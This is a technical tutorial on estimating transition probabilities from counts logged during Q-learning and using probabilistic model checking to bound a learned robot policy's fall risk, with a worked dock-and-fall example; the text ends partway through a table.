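# Estimating a Transition Model from Counts Logged During Reinforcement Learning, and Verifying Safety with It

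## Why verifying a learned policy needs a model of its environment

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Many common algorithms are model-free, meaning they learn what to do without estimating how the environment works. That is enough if reward is the only concern, but not if someone also wants to know how safe the agent is, for instance whether a robot has at most a 2% chance of falling before it reaches its charging station. *Verification and repair of control policies for safe reinforcement learning* (Tacchella, 2017) describes the goal as bounding the risk that the agent damages itself or its surroundings once learning is over.

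Computing such a risk requires the probability of each transition the environment can make from one situation to the next. A model-free learner never calculates these probabilities, but it goes through thousands of transitions during training, and a few extra lines of code can count them. Probabilities estimated from the counts can then replace the true ones in the risk calculation. The calculation is easiest to follow with the true probabilities, so that version comes first.

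### States, actions and policies

The standard description of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability P(s,a,s') that taking action a in state s leads to state s'. For each state and action, these probabilities add up to 1. In reinforcement learning the MDP also includes rewards, which the safety calculation does not use.

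"Markov" refers to the Markov property, the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that affects those probabilities. If a robot's wheels slip more after it has crossed a puddle, the state has to include whether the wheels are wet. Otherwise, the probability of slipping at a given location is a mixture of the wet and dry probabilities that varies with the robot's route. Counting also depends on the assumption, because it pools all visits to the same state as if they were alike.

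A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy fixes one action per state, while a randomised policy gives each action a in state s a probability π(a|s).

The running example is a small robot that has to drive along a platform to a dock. Its policy chooses "forward" in the state Start and "recover" in the state Edge.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
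| Start | forward | Dock | 0.80 |
| Start | forward | Edge | 0.20 |
| Edge | recover | Start | 0.95 |
| Edge | recover | Fall | 0.05 |

Dock and Fall both end the episode, and Fall is the only unsafe state. The numbers are invented, and the example treats them as the true values, which nobody would know in a real application.

### What Q-learning keeps from each transition

Q-learning is the textbook model-free algorithm. Its only memory is a table with one number Q(s,a) for each state and action: an estimate of the total future reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s'. It then changes one entry:

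Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a' of Q(s',a') ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the new experience moves the old estimate. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

Suppose the robot is at the Edge, with a reward of +1 for docking, −1 for falling and 0 otherwise, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Q(Edge, recover) is currently 0.5, and the best value at Start is 0.8. If the robot recovers, the entry becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.522. If it falls, the entry becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.35. In both cases the agent uses the transition for one update and then discards it, so an inspector cannot tell from the table how many times the robot tried to recover or how many of those attempts ended in a fall.

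Q-learning lets agents find good actions "without requiring them to build maps of the domains", as Watkins and Dayan (1992) write in *Q-Learning*. They proved that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink so that their sum diverges while the sum of their squares stays finite.

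Even a perfect table of action values does not show how risky each action is. An action value is an average, and actions with different risks can have the same average. For example, an action that always ends the episode with reward 0 has value 0, and so does one that ends it with +1 half the time and with a fall, at −1, the other half.

Watkins and Dayan close by noting that if the agent stores its transitions and replays them repeatedly, in the limit Q-learning finds the best actions for the observed sample of the environment rather than for the environment itself. The agent's experience therefore contains an estimate of the transition probabilities, but one-pass Q-learning doesn't retain it.

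The probability of a fall can in principle be learned directly, without a model. If the reward is 1 for a fall and 0 for everything else, with no discounting, the value of a state under a given policy is exactly its fall probability. The difficulty is knowing when the estimate is accurate enough. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) reviews earlier methods, including a model-free algorithm that converges but gives no bound on its current error. Another, built on a variant of Q-learning, has a guarantee, but on a system of only 12 states it would have to simulate for longer than the age of the universe before changing a single value. The paper's own algorithm builds a partial model from transition counts and often gives reasonably precise results within minutes. This is good evidence for using a model whenever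 the answer needs an error bound.

### Stating the safety bound

In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) separate checks on single decisions from checks on behaviour over many steps. A single-decision check might establish that a navigation policy never picks "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, even with some sensor noise. This requires analysing only the policy, usually a neural network, and no model of the environment. Checking whether the robot will eventually collide with something also requires the environment's dynamics, which must either be known or be something that can be approximated conservatively. Single-decision checks can't replace this analysis because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors compound.

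In the running example, "Recover" may well be the best possible action at the Edge, but inspecting that choice will not reveal that the action fails one time in twenty.

The safety requirement used from here on is an upper limit λ on a probability over many steps: the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state is at most λ. Engineers write such requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, a formal language for statements about the probability of events along a path. In PCTL the requirement reads

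P≤λ [ F unsafe ]

where F stands for "at some point in the future". Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, use the same formula as the safety requirement for a learning agent. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) has an example with collisions and a limit of 0.01. It also separates two things one can ask of the software. A property such as P≤0.01 is either true or false of a model, while a query returns the probability itself. The query is often more useful, since a risk of 1.9% and a risk of 0.1% both satisfy a 2% limit.

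PCTL can also put a deadline on the event, as in "reaches an unsafe state within 200 steps". The robot's requirement has no deadline, and its λ is 0.02.

### From a fixed policy to a risk

Once the policy is fixed, nobody has any choices left to make and only chance remains. The MDP turns into a Markov chain, a set of states with one probability for each move between them. For a randomised policy, each of those probabilities is an average over the actions:

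Pπ(s,s') = sum over a of π(a|s) · P(s,a,s')

The robot's policy is deterministic, so its chain has the same four probabilities as the table above.

Write x(s) for the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from s. Three rules determine it:

- x(s) = 1 if s is unsafe.
- x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to an unsafe state.
- Otherwise x(s) = sum over s' of Pπ(s,s') · x(s').

Under the last rule, the risk now is the average of the risks one step later. For a finite chain, the rules form a set of linear equations with exactly one solution.

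Without the zero rule, the equations have more than one solution. A robot in the Dock stays there, so the averaging rule alone gives x(Dock) = x(Dock), which any number satisfies. Setting x(Dock) to 1 would make x(Start) equal to 1 as well and still satisfy every equation. Ashok and colleagues fix such states at 0 and note that the true probabilities are the smallest solution of the system. The set of zero states depends only on which transitions are possible, so a transition missing from the model can cause a larger error than a slightly wrong probability.

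For the robot, x(Dock) = 0 and x(Fall) = 1, which leaves two equations:

x(Start) = 0.80 × 0 + 0.20 · x(Edge)

x(Edge) = 0.95 · x(Start) + 0.05 × 1

Substituting the second into the first gives x(Start) = 0.19 · x(Start) + 0.01, so

x(Start) = 0.01 / 0.81 = 1.23%

In that fraction, 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01 is the robot's chance of going to the Edge and falling on each pass, and 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 is its chance of ending up back at Start to try again. The retries raise the total chance of a fall from 1% to about 1.23% (exactly 1/81), or one fall in 81 episodes on average.

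The policy meets the 2% limit, which applies only to the risk from the state where the episode starts. The risk from the Edge is higher, at 5/81 (about 6.2%).

Software for larger models often uses value iteration, which sets every unknown to 0 and then repeatedly applies the averaging rule to all states. After n rounds, the value at Start is the probability of a fall within n steps, which is 1% after two rounds, 1.19% after four and 1.226% after six. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) describe value iteration as the method of choice in most modern tools. They add that a matching sequence of upper bounds is necessary to know when to stop.

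The result applies to only one policy. Suppose the robot could also "dash" from Start, reaching the Dock and the Edge with probability 0.5 each. A policy that still dashes 10% of the time, perhaps as a leftover from exploration during training, would move from Start to the Edge with probability 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.23, and its fall risk would be 1.47%. A policy that always dashed would have a fall risk of 4.76%. Ji and Filieri apply the PCTL formula to the MDP before anyone has fixed a policy, so it must hold for every possible policy. With "dash" available, the robot's environment would fail that test, even though the learned policy passes.

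### Where the probabilities come from

The calculation above used probabilities from a table written down in advance, and some applications do have such a table. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) verifies a policy that orders blood platelets, which expire within about five days. The environment is an MDP from earlier research on a regional blood bank in the Netherlands, and its state consists of the weekday, the pending orders and the age of the stock. The software builds the Markov chain for the trained policy and computes a 2.9% probability of running out of platelets within 200 steps and a 1.1% probability of a full inventory. The agent was trained only on penalties for shortages and waste, weighted five to one, and neither probability could have been worked out from the total penalty. With a model like this one, counting transitions adds nothing, because the model already contains the exact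 probabilities.

Other applications have neither a model nor any record of how the environment behaves. No method can then justify a numerical estimate of the long-run risk, and only the single-decision checks can still be used.

Counting is useful when nobody can write the probabilities down but a simulator or a log exists. A simulator usually only produces a next state on request, without listing the possible next states and their probabilities, so it is not itself a model. In *Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement*, Pathak, Pulina and colleagues (2013) wanted the humanoid robot iCub to reach for objects close to obstacles with a demonstrably low chance of collision. They trained it in simulation so that trial and error would not break anything. Ji and Filieri assume an agent with no prior knowledge of its environment. They group its states into a simplified MDP and estimate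 the transition probabilities from the frequencies in the agent's own history.

A simpler way to estimate the risk of a single fixed policy is to run it many times, in a simulator or on the robot itself, and count the falls. This method is sound and needs no transition probabilities, but it takes new runs, and any change to the policy means starting the count again. At one fall in 81 episodes, ten falls would take about 810 episodes, and outside a simulator those falls are real. Transition counts can be reused because P(s,a,s') belongs to the environment and stays the same when the policy changes. Data from early in training, when the agent behaved quite differently, therefore still help to estimate the risk of the final policy.

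How much we can prove from the data depends on what else we know. Kueffner and colleagues use "grey box" for the case where we know the possible next states but not their probabilities, and "black box" for the case where we don't know the possible next states either. For a black box, we must also assume a lower limit on how small a non-zero transition probability can be. If a robot patrols the platform forever, a log of a million safe laps is consistent with a zero chance of falling, in which case the robot never falls, but also with a tiny fixed chance on each lap, in which case it eventually falls with probability 1.

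The quality of the estimate also depends on how the data can be collected. An experimenter who can place the robot directly at the Edge can collect as many recovery attempts as the estimate needs. One who can only restart the robot from Start has to wait for it to drift to the Edge, which happens on one "forward" in five. A log left over from training is fixed, so if the agent rarely visited the Edge, the log contains few recovery attempts, and getting more requires new runs.

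## Recording transition counts while the agent learns

When a Q-learning program updates its table, it already has the state, the action and the next state in memory. Counting the transition takes one extra line, and a second line counts the state in which each episode begins:

```
set every Q(s,a), N(s,a,s') and N0(s) to 0
for each episode:
    s ← starting state
    N0(s) ← N0(s) + 1                          (added)
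    repeat until the episode ends or hits the time limit:
        choose an action a in state s
        take a; receive reward r and next state s'
        N(s,a,s') ← N(s,a,s') + 1              (added)
        if s' ends the episode:   target ← r
        otherwise:                target ← r + γ · max over a' of Q(s',a')
        Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · target
        s ← s'
```

Counting transitions does not change the learning, because no other line of code reads N or N0. The agent picks its actions using Q and random numbers, and the update uses only Q, r and s'. Two runs with the same random seed, one with the counter and one without, should therefore produce identical tables of action values, which makes a good first test of the code. The counts do affect learning if the programmer uses them to set the learning rate, to reward the agent for trying rare actions, or to keep the agent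 safe during training, as some extensions of Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning do.

The robot's training run gives this log:

| State | Action | Next state | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | forward | Dock | 790 |
| Start | forward | Edge | 210 |
| Edge | recover | Start | 202 |
| Edge | recover | Fall | 8 |

All 798 episodes began at Start, so N0(Start) = 798. If episodes could begin in several states, N0 would give the weight for the risk from each one.

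The numbers have to balance. The robot was at Start 798 times because an episode began and 202 times because it had recovered, which matches the 1,000 times it drove forward. It reached the Edge 210 times and tried to recover 210 times. It docked 790 times and fell 8 times, which accounts for all 798 episodes. In general, every state that does not end an episode should satisfy

N0(s) + arrivals in s = departures from s + time-limit cut-offs in s

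A log that breaks this rule contains a recording error.

### Memory

A full table of counts has |S|·|S|·|A| entries, while the Q table has |S|·|A|. For 10,000 states and five actions, that means 500 million counters and 50,000 action values. Nearly all the counters would stay at zero, because an action usually leads to only a few different states. A dictionary that adds an entry the first time a transition occurs avoids storing these zeros. If each action in a state can lead to at most four next states, the dictionary holds at most 200,000 entries, and it never holds more entries than the agent has taken steps.

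Ashok and colleagues make the same comparison for their algorithm, and add that practical systems typically have a small fixed limit on the number of next states. In a robot benchmark from *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, by Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues, the Markov chain for the largest grid has 1,048,577 states and 8,376,323 transitions, or about eight per state. A full state-by-state table would need 1.1 trillion entries.

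It is worth using some of the saved memory to keep separate count tables for each stretch of training and each parallel copy of the environment. Several of the tests below need these separate counts, which can't be recovered from a total, and the tables are easy to add together later. A complete log of every step in order is even better if there is enough disk space.

### Origins in robotics

Shashank Pathak, Luca Pulina, Giorgio Metta and Armando Tacchella did much to develop the routine of learning a policy first and then checking it with a probabilistic model checker. They published on it in various combinations between 2013 and 2018. For the iCub reaching task, Pathak and colleagues automated the whole process of finding behaviour in the learned policy that could lead to a collision, using model checking tools, and then correcting it.

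A model checker of this kind needs a discrete set of states, but a robot arm moves through continuous space. In *Hierarchical Abstraction for Verifiable Learning*, Pathak, Pulina and colleagues wrote the iCub's low-level arm movements by hand, based on human movements, so that the learning took place over discrete states and actions. They could then treat the learned policy as a Markov chain and state the safety requirement in PCTL. They warn against dividing the original space into a very fine grid, because the complexity grows exponentially.

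In *Is verification a requisite for safe adaptive robots?*, Pathak, Metta and Tacchella (2014) argue that learning with several objectives at once is not enough to ensure that a robot's overall behaviour is safe. A policy can also change after it has been verified. In *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction*, Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella (2015) consider a robot that moves from the factory to a home, where its user may retune it and make a collision more likely. Transition counts suit that situation well because they can be reused for the retuned policy. By 2016 the group had enough case studies, on real and simulated robots, to compare three model checkers in *Evaluating probabilistic model checking tools for verification of robot control policies* (Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella, 2016).

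In the case studies of the 2018 article on verification and repair by Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella, the distribution of starting states is known in advance. When it isn't, it can be estimated, as a note in the article describes, by logging the state the agent senses at the beginning of each episode and computing the frequency of each state from that log. In the pseudocode, N0 counts these starting states, and N(s,a,s') counts the transitions at every later step.

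### Time limits

Most training programs limit the length of an episode so that a stuck agent doesn't run forever. Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement learning environments, distinguishes "termination", where the environment reaches a real ending such as a goal, from "truncation", where the time limit stops the episode. Its predecessor, Gym, had a single "done" signal for both. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, most Gym users treated the two as identical. According to the foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, the library has returned them separately since version 0.26, but a program can easily merge them again. A GitHub user reported a deep Q-learning agent whose code combined them with "or".

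The mistake also harms learning. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes it as common and says it makes the agent overlook the reward it could still have collected after the cut-off. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from not treating cut-offs as endings in simulated walking tasks, where the default limit is 1,000 steps. In one of these tasks, HalfCheetah, episodes end only at the cut-off, so if a log merged the two signals, every ending it recorded would be false.

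The safety calculation treats a false ending as a state after which nothing bad can happen. Suppose episodes are limited to two steps. A robot that drifts to Edge and recovers then reaches the limit as it returns to Start. The program should log an ordinary transition from Edge to Start and, separately, one cut-off at Start. If it records a safe ending instead, the model contains no second attempts, and the computed fall risk is 1% rather than the true 1.23%. If it marks Start itself as an ending, the computed risk from Start is zero.

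A histogram of episode lengths helps to find this error. A spike at exactly the time limit should match the number of recorded cut-offs. Another test is to look for "ending" states from which the agent also departs, since a real ending has no departures. (Sometimes the deadline is a genuine part of the task, for instance because the battery runs out. The time remaining then belongs in the state.)

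### Automatic resets

Many training loops reset the environment as soon as an episode ends. *Design Decisions*, in the documentation of the reinforcement learning library gxm, explains that when an episode is truncated, the observation the program receives after the last step is therefore the first one of the next episode. The library stores the real next state in a separate field, and the transition counts should use that state.

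If the reset works the same way after real endings, the program records an arrival at Start each time the robot docks or falls. In the robot's log, "forward" then leads to Start 790 times and to the Edge 210 times, while "recover" leads to Start all 210 times. Fall never appears, so the calculated risk is zero.

The problem doesn't affect the agent's performance, because Q-learning ignores the next state after a real ending and so learns just as well with the wrong one. Counting the endings reveals the problem, since 798 finished episodes must include 798 arrivals in Dock or Fall and this log has none.

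Other environments use a separate step for the reset, and a carelessly written program logs that step as a transition from Dock to Start. In the resulting model, the robot sets off again after every successful docking until it eventually falls, so the computed risk is 100%. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* follows the right principle for cut-offs, that the agent should not experience a transition from the last state of one episode to the first state of the next.

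A short scripted run catches both kinds of reset error. The script drives the simulated robot to the Edge and repeats "recover" until it falls. The log should then have one transition from Edge to Fall and none out of Fall.

### Environments that change during training

The environment can change during training. Programmers may fix a bug in the simulator or make the task harder as the agent improves, and a real robot's wheels wear down. Counts from before and after such a change come from two different environments, so a model estimated from their sum describes a mixture of the two. The mixture depends on how often the agent visited each state in each period.

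The test is to split the log by time and compare the frequencies. Suppose 7 of the robot's 8 falls came in the first 105 recovery attempts and only 1 in the last 105. If nothing had changed, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 7% of the time, so this split would be a reason to look for a cause but not proof of one. With thousands of attempts, the same comparison can detect much smaller changes. If the environment did change, it is safest to use only the counts from the version in which the robot will work.

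Splitting by time does not help if the simulator draws a new floor friction at random for every episode, because the mixture is then the same throughout. Friction persists within an episode, which breaks the Markov property. One way to detect this is to compare first and second recovery attempts within the same episode. On a slippery floor both are more likely to fail, so episodes that reach a second attempt tend to have better grip. If second attempts succeed clearly more often than first ones, friction (or something like it) should be part of the state.

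### Logs from parallel workers

To save time, many programs train on several copies of the environment at once, each run by a "worker". Sharing one log between workers causes problems, but if each worker keeps its own table, the tables can be added up, since a count does not depend on the order of events.

- If a program reads a shared log line by line, it may pair a state from one worker with the next state from another. The result is transitions that cannot happen, such as a jump across the platform. Listing all the transitions that occurred only once or twice is a good way to spot them.
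- If two workers read the same counter at the same moment, both may see 41 and both write 42, losing one transition. The sum of all counts should equal the total number of steps that the environments report.
- If two workers start with the same random seed, they may produce identical episodes. The frequencies still look plausible, but the log seems to contain twice as much evidence as it does. Comparing the workers' episodes step by step will show the duplicates.

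A crash can also create duplicates if the program restores an earlier copy of the agent, keeps the counts logged after that copy was saved, and then repeats the same training with the same random numbers. Saving and restoring the counts together with the agent prevents this. Comparing frequencies between workers, as between periods, shows whether one worker was running a different version of the environment.

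### Actions the agent stops trying

A learning agent explores a lot at first and less later on, so the log contains little data on actions it gave up early. Suppose the robot has the "dash" action again, and that in episode k it explores with probability 1/k, choosing between "forward" and "dash" at random. If it otherwise chooses "forward", it would dash on the first move in only about 3.6 of 798 episodes on average, which is too few to estimate the risk of dashing.

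This matters only if the policy under test uses the action. The useful check is therefore to list every state-action pair that the final policy can reach, with its count N(s,a), from smallest to largest. For the robot, the list contains "recover" with a count of 210 and "forward" with a count of 1,000. If a non-terminal state on the list has no recorded transitions under the policy's action, the model has no information about what happens next, and the state must not be treated as a safe terminal state.

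Good policies make this harder, because an agent that has learned to stay away from danger collects little data about dangerous states. All the robot's information on falling comes from 210 recovery attempts, 8 of which failed. Keeping some exploration throughout training helps, if falls during training are acceptable. (The agent's past results influence which actions it tries again, and this complicates the error bounds in a later section.)

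### If nobody kept a log

Many agents that finished training without logged counts still have a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that the learning algorithm reuses for updates. Counting each stored transition once gives a usable but limited table. A buffer has a fixed size and usually overwrites its oldest entries, so one that holds a million transitions after 50 million steps covers only the last 2% of training, when exploration was at its lowest. Some buffers store the state several steps later instead of the next state, and some keep only a merged "done" signal. The counts should come from the buffer's contents, not from the samples the algorithm draws, because it may draw the same transition many times.

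The more reliable option is to run the finished policy again and count its transitions. All the new data then come from actions the policy uses, and the policy no longer changes in response to its results. This is usually the best choice in a simulator, where falls do no damage.

A third possibility is to recover the transition probabilities from the agent itself. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that this is possible if the agent is good enough at a wide range of goals. Their method offers the agent two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues.

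If someone puts the robot back on the platform after every fall, it can always try again. We could then tell it to either begin with action A and fall at most k times in the next 100 recovery attempts, or begin with action B and fall more than k times. Its first action shows which goal it is pursuing. If the true fall probability is 5%, the robot has a 44% chance of falling at most 4 times and a 56% chance of falling more than 4 times, so B is the best choice for k = 4. For k = 5, the chance of falling at most 5 times is 62%, so A is the best choice. We can infer from the switch between k = 4 and k = 5 that the fall probability is close to 5%.

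The accuracy depends on two numbers. The depth n is how many sub-goals the agent can achieve in sequence, and the failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent: its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true value. For P = 5%, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 3.3 percentage points, which is far too coarse for checking a 2% safety bound. Getting it down to half a point would take goals with more than 4,200 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues note that the error can be very large relative to P when P is small, so an agent does not have to learn rare transitions in order to satisfy the theorem. In safety work these are often the ones that matter.

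The theorem also requires a finite, fully observed environment with fixed transition probabilities, at least two actions, and a route from every state to every other. The robot's environment fails the last condition because no transition leads out of Dock or Fall. The agent must also have a deterministic policy that takes goals as input. The paper proves that no method can recover anything about the transition probabilities from agents that pursue only immediate outcomes.

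In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though the agents failed completely on some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. But those agents had learned from recorded random behaviour, so anyone with the recordings could have counted the transitions directly.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the conditions. The result now covers partially observed environments, and also randomised policies as long as δ is below one half. For a randomised policy, we learn from which first action the agent chooses more than half the time. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original statement assumed. But the agent must still accept goals, and an ordinary Q-learner trained only to reach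 the dock does not. For that agent, the transition data has to come from a replay buffer or fresh runs.

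## Turning the counts into transition probabilities

The obvious estimate of a transition probability is the fraction of attempts that led to that next state:

P̂(s,a,s') = N(s,a,s') / N(s,a)

Here N(s,a) is the number of times the agent took action a in state s, and the hat marks an estimate. The robot drove forward 1,000 times and reached the Edge 210 times, so its estimated chance of reaching the Edge is 0.21. It fell on 8 of its 210 recovery attempts, so its estimated chance of falling during recovery is 8/210 ≈ 0.0381. An MDP that uses these estimates in place of the true probabilities is called an empirical model.

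### Maximum likelihood

These fractions are the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning that no other transition probabilities would make the recorded log more probable. To see why, write the probability of the log as a product, with one factor for each starting state, one for each action the agent chose and one for each next state. The factors for starting states and actions do not involve P. This is true even for an agent that is still learning, because its choices depend only on what it has already observed. What remains is

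product over all s, a, s' of P(s,a,s')^N(s,a,s')

The likelihood does not depend on the order of the transitions. *Estimation and uncertainty of reversible Markov models* (2015) makes the same point about Markov chains. It calls the table of counts a "sufficient statistic", which means the table gives the same likelihood as the full sequence.

Each state-action pair has its own factors, so we can maximise them one pair at a time. For "recover" at the Edge, with fall probability p, the factors are p⁸(1 − p)²⁰². The logarithm of this expression has slope 8/p − 202/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 8/210.

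With more than two next states, the argument is similar. Shifting a little probability to s' raises the log-likelihood at a rate of N(s,a,s')/P(s,a,s'). If this ratio were higher for one next state than for another, moving probability from the second to the first would raise the log-likelihood. The ratios are therefore all equal at the maximum, so the probabilities are proportional to the counts. Since the probabilities add up to 1, they must be N(s,a,s')/N(s,a). Fischer (2025) proves in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* that for a single recorded run this solution is unique, apart from states that the chain can never reach.

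The most likely value can still be wrong. The robot's log is only about 1.4 times as probable with a fall probability of 3.81% as with the true 5%. (The next section works out how large the error could be.)

### Outcomes that never occurred

If a transition never occurred, its maximum-likelihood estimate is zero. Suppose the robot has tried to recover 20 times and has not fallen. If the true probability of falling is 5% per attempt, this happens 36% of the time. The empirical model then has no path to the Fall state, so the calculated risk of falling is zero and the policy satisfies any limit on that risk.

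A log of one unbroken run is an extreme case. Fischer considers properties in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about a single infinite run, such as "the robot eventually falls". If the logged run ends in a state it has already visited, the estimated chain gives every such property a probability of 0 or 1 from that state onward. The patrolling robot with its log of safe laps gets an estimated risk of 0. Fischer therefore uses the chain only for a yes-or-no prediction and calculates the confidence in that prediction separately, using a known lower limit on the transition probabilities.

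The usual way to avoid zeros is to add a small "pseudo-count" α to every count:

P̂(s,a,s') = (N(s,a,s') + α) / (N(s,a) + K·α)

where K is the number of possible next states. In Bayesian terms, we start with a Dirichlet prior, which is a probability distribution over all the ways of dividing a total probability of 1 among K outcomes. With α = 1, all the divisions are equally plausible at the start. The data turn the prior into another Dirichlet distribution, and the formula gives its mean. *Marginal Log-Likelihood Increments under Dirichlet-Smoothed Markov Estimation* (2026) applies this estimator to workflow logs. *On Learning Markov Chains* (2018) explains one reason for its popularity: a common measure of the distance between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, becomes infinite if the estimate is zero for something that can happen.

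The next table shows the results for 20 recovery attempts without a fall, with K = 2. The last column uses the true 20% chance of drifting to the Edge.

| Pseudo-count α | Estimated chance of a fall per attempt | Risk from Start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximum likelihood) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.12% |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 0.59% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 1.12% |

Every row uses the same data, so the differences come entirely from the choice of α. The last row is close to the true values of 5% and 1.23% only by luck. If the true chance of a fall were 0.1% per attempt, the same estimate would be 45 times too high.

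A pseudo-count also does not turn the estimate into an upper limit. Under the α = 1 prior, 20 recoveries without a fall still leave a 34% chance that the fall probability is above 5%.

Pseudo-counts should go only to next states that are known to be possible, because a large K can distort the estimates. Suppose 1 is added to every entry in the table for an environment with 10,000 states. If 20 attempts all led to the same next state, that state's estimate would be 21/10,020, or 0.2%, and the remaining 99.8% would go to states that the agent never reached from there. A large K can also hide a danger. If 2 of 20 attempts ended in a fall and K is 100, the estimated fall probability is 3/120, or 2.5%, instead of 10%.

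The amounts added to the counts have less effect as data accumulate. For the robot's full log, adding 1 to each count raises the estimated fall probability per attempt from 3.81% to 4.25%, and the risk from Start from 1.00% to 1.12%.

### Actions with no data

If the agent never tried action a in state s, the fraction is 0/0. The Dirichlet formula gives 1/K for every next state, which is the prior.

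The first thing to check is whether the action is possible. In *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012) learn models of systems without knowing in advance which actions are permitted. They allow every action to be tried in every state. A forbidden action leaves the state unchanged and produces an error message, so the log can be used to distinguish impossible actions from untried ones. Impossible actions can be left out of the model.

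An untried action that the policy will use is more of a problem. Suppose one of the robot's 790 successful drives had instead ended in a new state, Ledge, where an operator stopped the episode. The policy chooses "reverse" at the Ledge, and the agent has never tried it. The estimated risk then depends on what we assume "reverse" does:

| Assumed result of "reverse" | Risk at Ledge | Risk from Start | Cautious? |
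|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, so the robot stays put | 0% | 1.00% | No |
| Each of the five states equally likely | 26% | 1.04% | No |
| A certain fall | 100% | 1.13% | Yes |
| Worst of all five states | 100% | 1.13% | Yes |
| Worst of Start, Edge and Dock | 4.8% | 1.01% | Only if no other state is possible |

The easiest mistake is to leave the action out. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Markov Chains* (2009) uses the convention that a state with no recorded departures leads back to itself with probability 1. This keeps the table of probabilities valid, but it makes the Ledge appear perfectly safe in a safety calculation. Replacing "reverse" with an action the agent did try is no better, because the result then describes a different policy.

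*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) also uses the equal split for untried actions, but only to keep the probabilities valid. A separate penalty makes the method cautious. For an untried action, the penalty is large enough to reduce the estimated value to zero, the lowest possible. A programmer who copies the equal split without the penalty loses that protection.

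Treating the action as a certain fall is cautious because no real outcome can be worse, but it may make a safe policy fail the check. In the table, the gap between 1.00% and 1.13% is the estimated probability that the robot ever reaches the Ledge, so the untried action makes little difference here. If 10 of the 1,000 drives had ended at the Ledge, the two figures would be 1.00% and 2.26%. Whether the policy meets the 2% limit would then depend on the untried action, so it would be sensible to try it.

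Allowing any next state is more flexible. When a state-action pair has no data, *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) lets the probability of each next state be anything from 0 to 1 and evaluates the policy under the least favourable choice. For a limit on falls, that choice is to go straight to Fall, so the result is the same as before, but it can differ for other requirements. If the limit is on the average length of an episode, sending the robot to Fall ends the episode immediately and makes the policy look quick, so the least favourable choice is to keep the robot moving. Knowing the layout of the platform can also shorten the list of next states, as in the table's last row.

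Data from elsewhere can sometimes fill the gap. A designer who knows that two transitions have the same probability, perhaps because two edges have identical surfaces, can pool their counts. Schnitzer and colleagues extend this to probabilities that are related but not equal. In their example, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable channels, and its chance of success at each position is a known weighted sum of the two unknown reliabilities. Data from some positions therefore narrow down the probabilities at others, even those with no data. But the designer has to know the relationship, since two edges that look alike may not be equally slippery.

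### Combining the estimates with the policy

The Markov chain for a policy π is again an average over its actions, now using the estimates:

P̂π(s,s') = sum over a of π(a|s) · P̂(s,a,s')

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) and *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) both check randomised policies on this kind of chain.

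For the robot's policy, the risk equations become

x(Start) = 0.21 · x(Edge)

x(Edge) = (202/210) · x(Start) + 8/210

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x(Start) = 0.202 · x(Start) + 0.008, so

x(Start) = 0.008 / 0.798 = 1.00%

The true risk is 1.23%. The estimate is too low mainly because the robot happened to fall only 8 times in 210 attempts, when the average would be 10.5.

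**π must be the policy that will be deployed.** The data usually come from a different, exploring policy. Suppose the log also includes 200 uses of "dash" from Start, half of which led to the Edge, and that the trainer stopped the episode after each dash. The counts for "forward" and "recover" stay the same. The estimated risk now depends on which policy goes into the formula:

| Policy at Start | Chance of moving to Edge | Estimated fall risk |
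|---|---|---|
| Always forward | 0.210 | 1.00% |
| Dash 10% of the time | 0.239 | 1.18% |
| Always dash | 0.500 | 3.67% |
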